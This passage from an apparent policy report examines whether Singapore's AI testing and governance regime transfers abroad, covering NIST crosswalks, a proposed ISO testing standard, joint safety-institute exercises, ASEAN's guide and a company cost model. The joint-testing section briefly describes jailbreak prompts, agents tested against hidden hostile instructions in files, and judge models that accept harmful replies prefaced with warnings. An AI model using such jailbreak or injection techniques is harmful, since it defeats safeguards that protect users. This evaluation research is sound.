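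Researchers could test for premature load bearing by comparing offices with similar staff and access, some of which had to cover every public AI system immediately while others started with one sector. The argument would gain support if the offices with broad duties found fewer faults even in the systems that both groups examined.

To find negative lessons, researchers would have to look for governments that studied Singapore's system and chose not to adopt parts of it. Cabinet papers, consultation responses and reports of study visits could show what officials rejected and why. For example, a federation might have decided against a national laboratory because its regional governments would have refused to cooperate, and given them free testing tools instead.

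## Whether tests and standards work without the institution behind them

A federation that gave its regional governments free testing tools instead of building a national laboratory would need those tools to work without the agency that wrote them. Optimists expect they would, since the software and the published standards are the same in every country. Sceptics reply that a test is useful only when people nearby choose its questions, settle unclear cases, keep it up to date and get companies to act on the results. If IMDA's staff do most of that work, a country that downloads the tools gets only the smaller part of the regime.

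Researchers can check much of this by seeing whether testers who work separately get the same result from the same method, and whether anyone abroad changes a product because of it. The evidence on agreement between testers is fairly good, but there is hardly any on product changes.

### One row of a crosswalk

IMDA and NIST published their first crosswalk, a two-column table, in October 2023. The left column lists items from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The right column identifies the corresponding AI Verify checks by number.

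Suppose a company in Chicago already follows NIST's framework, and a customer in Singapore asks it for an AI Verify report. The company starts with the first row of NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and AI Verify* (2023). This row is GOVERN 1, which requires a company's policies and practices for managing AI risk to be in place, transparent and effective. The crosswalk matches it to 17 entries under nine headings, from transparency to human oversight. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024), the first entry, Transparency 1.1.1, is that the company should align with three sets of guidance from Singapore's data protection commission.

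The Chicago company may have excellent policies without ever having read that guidance. Its staff can use the row to find the relevant part of AI Verify, but they still have to do the check. A company that had completed all 17 entries would have plenty of evidence for GOVERN 1, so the crosswalk is more helpful to someone moving from AI Verify to NIST's framework than to someone moving the other way.

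The AI Verify Foundation has since made this check easier to use abroad. In the current checklist, companies in Singapore still follow the commission's guidance, while companies elsewhere follow whatever data protection law applies to them. But the check is now numbered 1.3.1, and 1.1.1 asks for a policy on communicating with consumers, so anyone who reads the 2023 crosswalk beside the current checklist will match GOVERN 1 to the wrong check. People at both institutions need to maintain a crosswalk to prevent such errors. NIST (2025) published another crosswalk that uses the new numbers, but it covers a separate NIST document on generative AI.

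The crosswalk also leaves out AI Verify's technical tests. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, NIST's framework has no testing software, so IMDA and NIST had nothing to match them to. A company can still use the test results when applying NIST's framework. For example, measurements of how often a model wrongly rejects applicants from different groups help with the part that deals with fairness.

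The crosswalk probably helps compliance staff a little by letting them reuse documents. The AI Verify Foundation presents it as a step towards lower costs for industry, but there appears to be no published estimate of the savings. Its effect on products is likely to be small, because both frameworks are voluntary and the crosswalk doesn't oblige an American agency to accept an AI Verify report.

### The proposed standard for testing generative AI

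Singapore's testing methods could become part of an international standard that Singapore does not own. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission would jointly publish the proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8. It covers red teaming and benchmarking, which means scoring a model on a fixed set of questions. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), the aim is to make results easier to reproduce and to compare across organisations and countries. The published descriptions cover testing methods and mention no pass mark.

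National standards bodies have to approve the text. More than 35 of them, including those of the United States, China and the United Kingdom, were due at the responsible committee's meeting in Singapore in April 2026. Under the general rules for such standards, a draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each country has one vote, so Singapore's counts as much as America's, and a federation's states can't block the standard.

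The proposed standard was "yet to be confirmed" that spring, according to Tao (2026) in *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust*, and IDM noted that review and balloting usually take several years. By the time the standard is published, testers may have replaced the methods it describes.

*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments can turn a published voluntary standard into a legal requirement by citing it in legislation. In a federation, several legislatures could do this separately, so one state might require the standard for AI that its hospitals buy while its neighbour ignored it. The paper also warns that countries interpret words such as "privacy" differently even when they agree to use them. The standard could make the methods independent of IMDA, but a committee would still have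 to revise them, laboratories apply them, and a buyer or regulator ask for the results.

### What happened when several institutes ran the same tests

The international network of AI safety institutes has produced the best evidence on whether a test gives the same result when different testers run it. It has published three joint exercises in which members compared methods on the same models. In late 2025 it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

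| Exercise | What the members tested | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model's skill at school mathematics, reading and general knowledge | 14, in the general knowledge test only | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025, multilingual part | Two models' responses to harmful requests | 10 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
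| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two models acting as agents | 9 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two other models acting as agents | English | United Kingdom, European Union, Australia |

In the 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school mathematics problems and scored it at 96.4, 94.8 and 89.9 per cent respectively. The American and Singaporean scores differed even though both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams traced the gap by exchanging code and logs and reading the transcripts together. They found differences in how their software picked out the final answer and in how much the model could write. After the corrections,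 Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

If a ministry had banned models that scored below 90 per cent, it would have banned this one because a fault in the testing had lowered Singapore's original figure.

Reading comprehension scores varied more, this time partly by design. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. Each score describes the model under particular conditions, so none of them is the single correct one.

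The mathematics gap came from details that anyone can write down, and it nearly vanished once the teams aligned them, so a good standard could prevent many such errors. But finding this one took experts who met every week and could see each other's code. A regional office working alone with a downloaded tool would have reported 89.9 per cent and had no reason to doubt it.

### Tests that need human judgement

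The February 2025 exercise concentrated on chatbot replies that might be harmful. People can disagree about whether a reply is harmful in a way they can't about the answer to a mathematics problem. Singapore led the exercise, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

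Singapore gave the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the replies, and then people at the institutes did too. The human judges found, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaking.

The judging model's judgements differed from people's on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. It often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Japan's contributors thought automatic judging showed promise as a screening tool, because in one model's 400 replies it never rejected an answer that people had accepted. But by their own figures, it also accepted 40 of the 81 replies in that set that human reviewers found unacceptable. In the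 other model's 400 replies, it accepted 19 of 30. An office that downloaded the test and relied on automatic judging would have missed about half of the unacceptable replies.

Canada's reviewers found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. Reviewers also sometimes judged similar replies differently. The English and French versions of a reply about disabling copyright protection were much alike, but the English-language reviewer thought it too vague to help anyone do it, while the French-language reviewer thought it detailed enough. However, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, rather than to disagreement between reviewers.

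These results favour the sceptics on one point. Anyone can run the public prompts, but somebody in each country has to check the assumptions they contain about law and acceptable conduct.

Testing agents made the judgements harder. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July 2025 exercise, which had the same nine participants. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each language. The exercise added Hindi to the languages tested and dropped Cantonese and Malay. An agent passed if it refused a malicious task, ignored hostile instructions hidden in a file, or completed an ordinary task safely. One agent passed 46 per cent of the time on average and the other 23 per cent. Some failures did no harm, because an agent could fail an ordinary task just by being unable to operate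 its tools.

Two models served as judges this time. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent, usually because the model's verdict was more lenient. The verdicts generally differed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Seah and colleagues also describe tasks with no agreed answer, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In a federation whose regions have different rules on health data, the correct verdict on the same log could be a pass in one region and a fail in another.

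### Tests that a computer can check

The cybersecurity part of the July exercise is the best evidence for the optimists' view. The United Kingdom led it, and testers there, in the EU AI Office and in Australia had two models try to find hidden text by breaking into practice computer systems. A program can check whether a model has found the text, so nobody has to judge whether its answer was acceptable.

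The testers varied the agents' instructions and removed individual tools, and neither change had a significant effect on success. Raising the setting that controls randomness worsened one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of test mattered most, since both models did far worse on the harder of the two sets of tasks. The testers ran the harder set with code from an American government centre, although the United States took no part in the exercise, so the method worked without the institution that had produced it.

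The shared tests still needed capable people to run them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya moved from judging replies in Kiswahili to writing ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Kenya's institute had no documented way to run the test differently if it disagreed with the scoring.

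Kenya and Canada were the only members with no documented run of any model. Australia, a rich federation like Canada, ran its own tests in both later exercises with help from researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025; exercise reports). Federalism therefore doesn't prevent a country from running these tests. Adan and colleagues caution that the documents don't show whether Canada chose its smaller role.

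Together the exercises are good evidence that several countries, including the federal United States, Canada and Australia, can do useful work with shared methods, although those that did not lead often depended on those that did. None of the three exercises was designed to change a developer's conduct, and the two later reports concealed which model had produced which result. There is no sign yet that the exercises have affected products. By November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no fourth published exercise.

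### Foreign use of AI Verify

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of companies outside Singapore that have completed an AI Verify assessment. The numbers of companies that showed interest in the 2022 pilot or joined the AI Verify Foundation don't measure this, because a company can do either without testing a product. The foreign firms in the assurance pilot did take part in tests, but Singapore organised the programme.

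Download counts wouldn't reliably measure how much the toolkit is used. A student may download it and never use it, and a bank may test 30 systems with a single download. Companies can also keep their reports private, so even IMDA may not know how many exist.

Project Moonshot, the toolkit for generative AI, has a better record. The network used it in the 2024 pilot alongside Inspect, a British platform, and Singapore's institute used it to run the main tests in the multilingual and fraud exercises. The other institutes mostly judged the results. This shows that foreign governments were willing to work with output from Singapore's software, which is weaker evidence than a foreign agency running the software on its own.

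AI Verify therefore passes the test of form almost everywhere, because anyone can download it. Its function abroad is unproven, and its effect there is unknown. IMDA could cheaply improve the evidence by asking foreign users to report how many systems they tested, what faults they found and whether they repaired them. The users who responded would probably be more enthusiastic than average, but even a biased sample of repaired faults would be more informative than a membership list.

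### What a security label needed in Finland, Germany and the United States

Singapore has already exported the results of a testing scheme in another field. In October 2020 its Cyber Security Agency launched the Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for smart devices such as cameras and door locks. The label has four levels. At the first, the manufacturer declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no default password shared across units. The second adds requirements for how the manufacturer designs and maintains the device. At the third, a laboratory examines the software for known weaknesses, and at the fourth, the laboratory tries to break into the device.

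Finland and Singapore agreed in October 2021 to recognize each other's labels for consumer devices. Finland's communications agency, Traficom, already ran a label, which the agreement treated as equivalent to Singapore's third level. Germany made a similar agreement with Singapore in October 2022, but at the second level, because the German label relied on the manufacturer's declaration. All three schemes drew on the same European technical standard. A Singaporean camera maker could then use one assessment in more than one market.

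A shared standard was not enough for recognition, because each foreign country had an agency with its own label, and that agency had to decide how much evidence a Singaporean label represented. AI Verify would be harder to recognise because it has neither levels nor a pass mark. A foreign agency could accept an AI Verify report as a record of tests, but it would still have to decide whether the results were good enough. The accredited testers that Singapore introduced in 2026 might be easier to recognise, because a foreign body could compare the conditions for accreditation with its own.

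Germany shows that a federation can accept a small state's label. It is an easy case, however, because federal law had made a single national body, the Federal Office for Information Security, responsible for the German label, so no regional government had to agree. Acceptance would be harder for AI used in hospitals or schools, since regional governments run many of them and could set their own conditions for buying AI.

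The United States had the technical expertise to run a label but struggled to start one. The Federal Communications Commission voted to create the voluntary Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024, using criteria that NIST had developed, and the White House launched it in January 2025. The commission had chosen a private company, UL Solutions, to coordinate the programme. In 2025 it opened an investigation into the company's ties to China, and UL Solutions withdrew that December, before any product carried the mark. At the end of 2025 the label had rules and a logo, but Singapore's agency still had no working American scheme with which to exchange recognition.

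The American case is a strong example of good criteria achieving little without a body to apply them. It is weaker evidence about federalism or litigation, because the immediate problem was a dispute over one company. The recognition agreements show only that agencies accepted each other's labels, which can save manufacturers from repeating tests. Researchers would have to compare labelled devices with similar unlabelled ones to show an effect on security.

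## Whether it matters that the adopter chose the model

Finland and Germany chose to recognise Singapore's security label. Rose's idea of lesson-drawing implies that such arrangements should last, because a government that chooses a model has a reason to make it work. A government that accepts a model to obtain a loan or a treaty may abandon it once the pressure ends, as some new members of the European Union did with their civil service reforms.

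Legal history suggests that whether a country chose its laws matters less than local conditions. Colombia was already independent when it chose the Spanish commercial code, which suited it badly. Australia and New Zealand were colonies when settlers brought English law, yet their courts became strong.

South-East Asia is a test case that involves AI directly, though adoption there has been only partial. In 2024 the ten countries that then belonged to ASEAN endorsed the same guide to AI governance, much of it taken from Singapore. They included Vietnam, a centralized one-party state; Malaysia, a federation; and Indonesia, a unitary state that leaves many public services to its districts and cities.

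### Schauer's argument about incentives

A government's free choice of a foreign law is not necessarily a good sign, because the government may not have chosen the law for its results. In *The Politics and Incentives of Legal Transplantation*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2000) proposed that the country supplying a law, the country receiving it and third parties such as campaign groups all have political, economic and reputational reasons for wanting a transfer, whether or not the law works well. Most earlier writers had presumed that a law's expected effectiveness largely determines whether other countries borrow it, but Schauer doubted this.

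All three have such reasons with AI. Singapore benefits if its neighbours' rules resemble its own, because companies with regional offices there can then follow one set of procedures. Tran (2026) adds a diplomatic motive in *Brokerage in the Black Box*: when great powers can't verify each other's claims about AI, a trusted state between them can gain influence by certifying systems and translating between rival sets of rules. A minister in a receiving country can show voters a new policy within months. Technology companies, as third parties, usually prefer guidance to binding law.

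Schauer offered these ideas as hypotheses, with examples and suggested tests, and did not measure how often incentives outweigh quality. But if he is right, a freely chosen model may suit the adopter no better than an imposed one. Researchers would need to know what officials had learned about a policy's results before adopting it.

### What the ASEAN Guide took from Singapore

ASEAN's voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) is for organisations that build or use "traditional" AI, such as systems that score loan applicants. Allen and colleagues noticed Singapore's influence on the guide, and a comparison with the second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC), leaves little doubt about that influence.

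Both documents divide their advice into the same four parts: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. Singapore renamed two of these parts for its 2020 edition, and the Guide uses the new names. A footnote in the Singaporean text says that having a human approve each decision isn't feasible in high-speed financial trading or practical in a driverless vehicle. The main text of the Guide says this in almost the same words.

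Singapore's framework has two principles: AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric. The Guide has seven, adding security and safety, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Some of these additions may come from the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, which the Guide's drafters consulted and which also include a requirement called "privacy and data governance". But they could also have come from Singapore, since AI Verify already covered most of the same subjects by 2022. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists Chinese, Japanese, British and American documents in connection with the Guide, as well as several from ASEAN members. Because the list is so long, a document's presence on it is weak evidence that it shaped the text.

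The Guide kept Singapore's risk assessment grid, which rates a system by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. It also kept the three levels of human involvement: a person makes each decision, a person supervises and can step in, or the system acts alone. It added labels for minimal, medium and high risk, which can change the result of the assessment.

An online shop's AI may often recommend the wrong groceries, but customers can ignore the recommendations. Singapore's framework discusses a similar case and concludes that no human needs to be involved, because the harm is slight however often it happens. The Guide defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability of harm, and calls for close human control of high-risk systems. Read literally, that definition covers the shop's AI, yet the Guide also gives product recommendations as an example of a system that can act alone.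 Whoever added the labels probably did not intend this contradiction, but a company that follows the Guide has to resolve it without guidance.

The Guide also contains a risk assessment template adapted from one by Singapore's data protection commission, as National Law Review notes.

Companies following the Guide should test systems before release, check whether the systems treat groups of people differently, and test again as conditions change. The Guide lists AI Verify as one of several optional tools. It does not give anyone in the region the job of testing AI.

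Singapore's framework has a short annex on algorithm audits, which it reserves for cases where a regulator requests one as part of a forensic investigation. The provision is narrow, but it connects the advice to someone with the authority to look inside a system. The Guide has annexes for the risk template and case studies, but none for audits. ASEAN has no power to make laws, so there was no regional regulator to name, although the Guide could have referred to national regulators.

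ASEAN followed Singapore again when it extended the Guide to generative AI in 2025. The extension's nine recommendations are generally similar to those in Singapore's framework for generative AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a note on the launch. The last two, on safety and alignment research and on AI for the public good, have the same headings in both documents (ASEAN, 2025).

### Why ASEAN followed Singapore and not Brussels

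In 2023 the European Union sent officials to a dozen Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, according to DW. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023) reports that they tried to persuade governments to adopt rules like the EU's, including compulsory disclosure of AI-generated content. The draft Guide Reuters saw that October was still voluntary and, unlike the EU's AI Act, did not list unacceptable uses. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries thought the EU was regulating before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits.

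This is good evidence that ASEAN's members had a real choice, since a much larger economy lobbied them and they declined. It also looks like a negative lesson, although the EU had not yet passed the Act, so the officials were judging its design.

ASEAN officials sent the confidential draft of the Guide to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and an IBM executive praised it for being close to NIST's risk framework. No public comparison shows what the companies asked for or what the drafters changed. The lobbying may have mattered little, because Singapore's framework had been voluntary since 2019 and a Guide based on it would have placed few demands on companies anyway.

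Investment gave governments another reason for caution, since a government hoping for the next data centre would not want the strictest rules in the region. *Beyond the Matrix*, from the American think tank CSIS, mentions 2024 commitments of $2.2 billion by Microsoft in Malaysia and $1 billion by Google for a data centre in Thailand, along with investment in the region by Huawei and Alibaba. The figures show how much was at stake, but not that any ministry weakened a rule because of it.

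Singapore was also the obvious source for a text. A business bulletin from ASEAN (2024) counted 25 Singaporean initiatives on AI governance and credited five other members mainly with national strategies. Singapore hosted the meeting at which ministers endorsed the Guide. Three of the Guide's six case studies come from Singapore, two of them from its government. Officials who needed a detailed document in English, with examples, had few alternatives nearby.

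### What Vietnam, Malaysia and Indonesia did next

The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* points out that because the Guide is voluntary, its effectiveness depends on how closely member states refer to it in their own policies. The three countries took different approaches.

Vietnam moved furthest from Singapore's approach. Its National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, which took effect the following March. The law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, much as the Guide does, but the resulting obligations are closer to the EU's. Providers of high-risk systems must show that they meet requirements before anyone uses them. The medium category covers systems that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI, which resembles the transparency rules in the EU's Act. South Korea, one of Vietnam's largest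 foreign investors, also has a binding AI law, which its parliament passed a year before Vietnam's. Vietnam's law strongly resembles both, but the resemblance does not show which one its drafters relied on, or whether they reached some of the same answers themselves.

Malaysia's science ministry published voluntary national AI guidelines seven months after ASEAN endorsed the Guide. Both documents have seven principles, but Malaysia's, which include the "pursuit of human benefit and happiness", were already in the country's AI roadmap for 2021–2025. That roadmap is on ITU's list, so if either the roadmap or the Guide influenced the other's principles, the roadmap may have influenced the Guide. The government opened a National AI Office in December 2024 and later began work on an AI bill. It has also looked beyond Singapore for partners. In November 2026, it called for closer cooperation between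 ASEAN and China on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

Indonesia's communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics in December 2023. Like Malaysia's guidelines, the circular is advisory. Ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide two months later, but a draft had been circulating since at least October. Indonesian officials may have drawn on that draft, on their own 2020 AI strategy, or on the international principles behind both. In 2025 the ministry put a national AI roadmap out for consultation and prepared presidential regulations, which don't need a vote in parliament.

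Companies in the region test AI, but it is hard to attribute this testing to the Guide. One of the Guide's case studies is Gojek, an Indonesian platform for transport and payments, which tries new models on a fixed set of data before releasing them. Gojek was already doing this when the Guide described it. The tests of a chatbot for Malaysian utilities took place in Singapore's assurance pilot, and Malaysia did not join the 2025 exercise in which AI safety institutes tested models in Malay. Nobody who follows the Guide has to report it, so any effect on products is hard to detect.

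### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia, not Singapore, led the region's next project, proposing an ASEAN AI Safety Network when it chaired ASEAN in 2025. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a government statement, describes the network as one of the economic priorities of Malaysia's year as chair. ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on the network in Kuala Lumpur that October.

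The network is voluntary and non-binding. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists its functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging cooperation between disciplines and helping members develop safeguards, but does not list testing models. The declaration left the network's working arrangements and funding to the digital ministers. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported that Malaysia would bring them a formal proposal in January. The ministers endorsed the declaration at their January meeting, and the secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026).

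Schauer's reputational incentives are visible here. ASEAN's secretary-general commended Malaysia's leadership and called the network the first of its kind with regional endorsement (Kao, 2025, *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*). A government that chairs ASEAN for one year needs something to announce before the year ends, and it can issue a declaration faster than it can set up a laboratory.

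Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, seems aware of the danger. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he argued at a panel in New Delhi in February 2026 that the work must outlast the governments that began it, that countries must be able to enforce standards so that these are not merely "strong on paper", and that they must keep enough expertise to anticipate new risks. A non-binding network can help with continuity and expertise, but enforcement has to come from its members.

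### Singapore's plans for 2027

Singapore takes over the ASEAN chair in 2027. Josephine Teo set out its plans in Jakarta in June 2026 (Baharudin 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Singapore will invest more in resources the whole region can use, including language models and governance toolkits, and work to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together. Teo called this "ASEAN's agenda", not just Singapore's.

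Shared tools could make Singapore's methods standard even if no government formally adopts them. If a ministry in Hanoi or Jakarta relies on a Singaporean toolkit, Singaporean engineers decide what the toolkit measures and when it changes, as they do with AI Verify. Teo has warned against defining "AI sovereignty" too narrowly, since few countries can own every layer of the technology. She also wants countries to be able to govern AI effectively and choose their own partners. A ministry that could only run someone else's tests would have a weak claim to be governing AI effectively.

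Trade rules may bind governments more firmly than the voluntary Guide does. ASEAN's members aimed to sign a Digital Economy Framework Agreement in November 2026, with common rules for digital trade and for moving data across borders. A company that tests AI in several countries would find it easier to use data from all of them. The members negotiated the agreement jointly, so it would be hard to call it coercion, but a government that later wanted stricter limits on data might have less freedom to set them.

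### Which mechanisms were at work

| Step | Likeliest mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN bases its Guide on Singapore's framework, 2024 | Imitation | Shared structure and wording, with little evidence of the framework's results |
| ASEAN declines the EU's approach, 2023–24 | Learning, perhaps competition | Officials' doubts about early regulation; rivalry for investment |
| Indonesia issues its circular, 2023 | Unclear | It appeared while the draft Guide was circulating |
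| Malaysia publishes its guidelines, 2024 | Mostly domestic | The principles were already in its own roadmap |
| ASEAN creates the safety network, 2025 | Imitation | It followed similar networks abroad and gave the chair something to announce |
| Vietnam passes its law, 2025 | Learning or imitation | Resemblance to European and Korean law |

The first row matters most for Singapore's reputation as a model. Its 2020 framework cites the variety of organisations that had adopted its practices as proof that it was relevant and easy to use. Adoption doesn't show that the practices made AI safer, so ASEAN's officials had little to learn from in the strict sense. They may also have copied the text because it was ready and writing another would have taken time. Convenience doesn't fit neatly under any of the four mechanisms, but it may be a small ministry's strongest reason for copying.

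None of these steps involved clear coercion, so the region offers limited evidence on whether choice matters. Vietnam, Malaysia and Indonesia all endorsed the Guide freely and then took different paths, so free choice can't explain the differences. Local conditions are a better explanation, but it isn't obvious which ones. Vietnam's centralized government could pass a binding law quickly, but the country also had trade reasons to follow Europe and Korea. Malaysia is a weak test of whether federalism matters, because its constitution gives the national government control of communications, trade and most health care. To find out whether pressure makes a policy less durable, researchers would need to compare these countries with one that adopted similar rules under threat.

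Endorsing the Guide also required almost nothing of these governments, so it is weak evidence of how much they wanted what was in it. Malaysia's secretariat needs money and staff every year, including years when another country holds the chair. Whether Malaysia and its partners keep paying for it will be better evidence of commitment than any of their signatures.

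## Whether voluntary testing needs a government that can legislate quickly

Endorsing the ASEAN Guide required almost nothing of governments, but a company that volunteers its product for testing has to take engineers off other work, may have to delay its launch, and risks the testers finding a fault that is expensive to repair. Singapore has no general law that makes companies accept these burdens, so something else must persuade them. They may volunteer because they expect the government to pass a law if they refuse. If so, a country with a slow or divided legislature could copy Singapore's sandbox and find that few companies use it.

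### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call this argument the shadow of hierarchy. Companies accept voluntary rules because they expect the government to impose binding ones otherwise. "Hierarchy" is the government's power to impose rules, and its "shadow" is the effect that power has on companies even when the government isn't using it.

*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, a 2008 article by Heritier and Sandra Eckert, examines voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries. The threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once they had avoided legislation, however, the threat weakened, and one industry performed better than the other because its market incentives were different. A threat may therefore persuade companies to sign an agreement but do much less to make them keep it.

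Meyer (2012), in *Political contestation in the shadow of hierarchy*, disputes that a threat is needed. He studies how standards were set for intermodal transport, in which a container moves between ships, trains and lorries. The European Commission's threat to tighten the rules turned a technical process into a political contest. Self-regulation failed, and the existing rules ended up looser than before. This single case shows that a stronger threat won't always produce more cooperation, though it can't show how often threats backfire.

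### A company's calculation

Suppose a company expects to sell a customer-service agent for five years. Voluntary testing would cost it $300,000. A law would require more tests and longer waits for approval, which would cost the company $400,000 for each year the law is in force. For simplicity, assume that the government will drop the idea of a law if the company tests.

A government that can pass the law within a year would impose it for four of the five years, at a total cost of $1.6 million. A government that needs four years would impose it for only one, at a cost of $400,000. Multiplying each figure by the probability of a law gives the expected cost of refusing to test.

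| Probability of a law if the company refuses | Expected cost if the law takes one year | Expected cost if the law takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| 25% | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| 80% | $1,280,000 | $320,000 |

With the fast government, testing is cheaper for the company once the probability of a law exceeds about 19 per cent (300,000 ÷ 1,600,000). The threshold rises to 75 per cent with the slow government, because a law that arrives when the product is nearly obsolete costs the company little. The speed of legislation therefore affects the company's choice separately from its likelihood.

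The assumption that one company's cooperation removes the threat of a law is generous, because in an industry with many companies a single volunteer may barely affect the government's decision. If testing lowered the probability of a law from 50 to 45 per cent, it would save the company only $80,000 even with the fast government. Every company might prefer an industry that tests its products and avoids a law, but each might leave the testing to the others. A regulator who knows the main companies can put pressure on those that hold back, which is easier in Singapore than in a country with thousands of developers.

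Companies can also leave. If a company earns only $50,000 a year in a country, it would withdraw its product before it let a law there cost it more than $50,000 a year. Even a fast government that was certain to act could then threaten it with a loss of only $200,000, which is less than the cost of testing. An American AI developer can leave Singapore more easily than a local bank can, so a small state's laws are a much weaker threat to foreign developers than to companies at home.

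### How quickly Singapore passes laws

Allen and colleagues think the government's "latent capacity" to act swiftly sets Singapore apart from countries where legislation takes longer and meets more opposition. Several recent laws support their claim about speed.

| Law | Introduced | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Powers against online falsehoods | 1 April 2019 | 8 May 2019 |
| Emergency measures for the covid pandemic | 7 April 2020 | 7 April 2020 |
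| Powers against foreign interference | 13 September 2021 | 4 October 2021 |
| Ban on deepfakes of election candidates | 9 September 2024 | 15 October 2024 |

These dates leave out the preparation. Parliament set up a committee on online falsehoods in January 2018, about 16 months before it voted on the falsehoods law. But once the government had a bill, companies had little hope of stopping it. Technology companies publicly criticised the falsehoods bill, and Parliament still passed it by 72 votes to 9. A company in Singapore can therefore treat a minister's promise of a law as nearly equivalent to the law.

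A government that can legislate quickly may still be unlikely to do so. In 2024 Allen and colleagues saw no indication that Singapore would soon introduce a general AI law, yet within months 17 organisations had put applications into the assurance pilot. The prospect of such a law probably wasn't why they joined. Banks and hospitals already answer to regulators with binding powers, which may have influenced some participants. The pilot was cheap to join, and participants could keep their results private. Singapore may have attracted them mainly because it asked for very little. Programmes that demand more, such as publishing faults or delaying a launch, would be a better test of whether companies fear a law.

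### What Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to do

Microsoft was one of two American companies that signed memorandums of understanding with Singapore in 2026, signing with IMDA on 12 June. Microsoft and IMDA will develop ways to test AI models together, including how safely the models operate in different languages, and exchange information on good practice, according to Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. Singapore also wants to explore ways to get access to frontier models, the most advanced ones. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft isn't a leading developer of frontier models, as OpenAI and Google are, but noted that it has its own model and offers other developers' models through its cloud service.

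Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information on 14 October. *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that the company pledged to hold technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety and security. The agreement also covers training and responsible adoption. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said that Singapore would not get priority access to unreleased models. He also said the company was committed to sharing information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could. He said this in answer to questions at a press conference, so it may not be part of the agreement.

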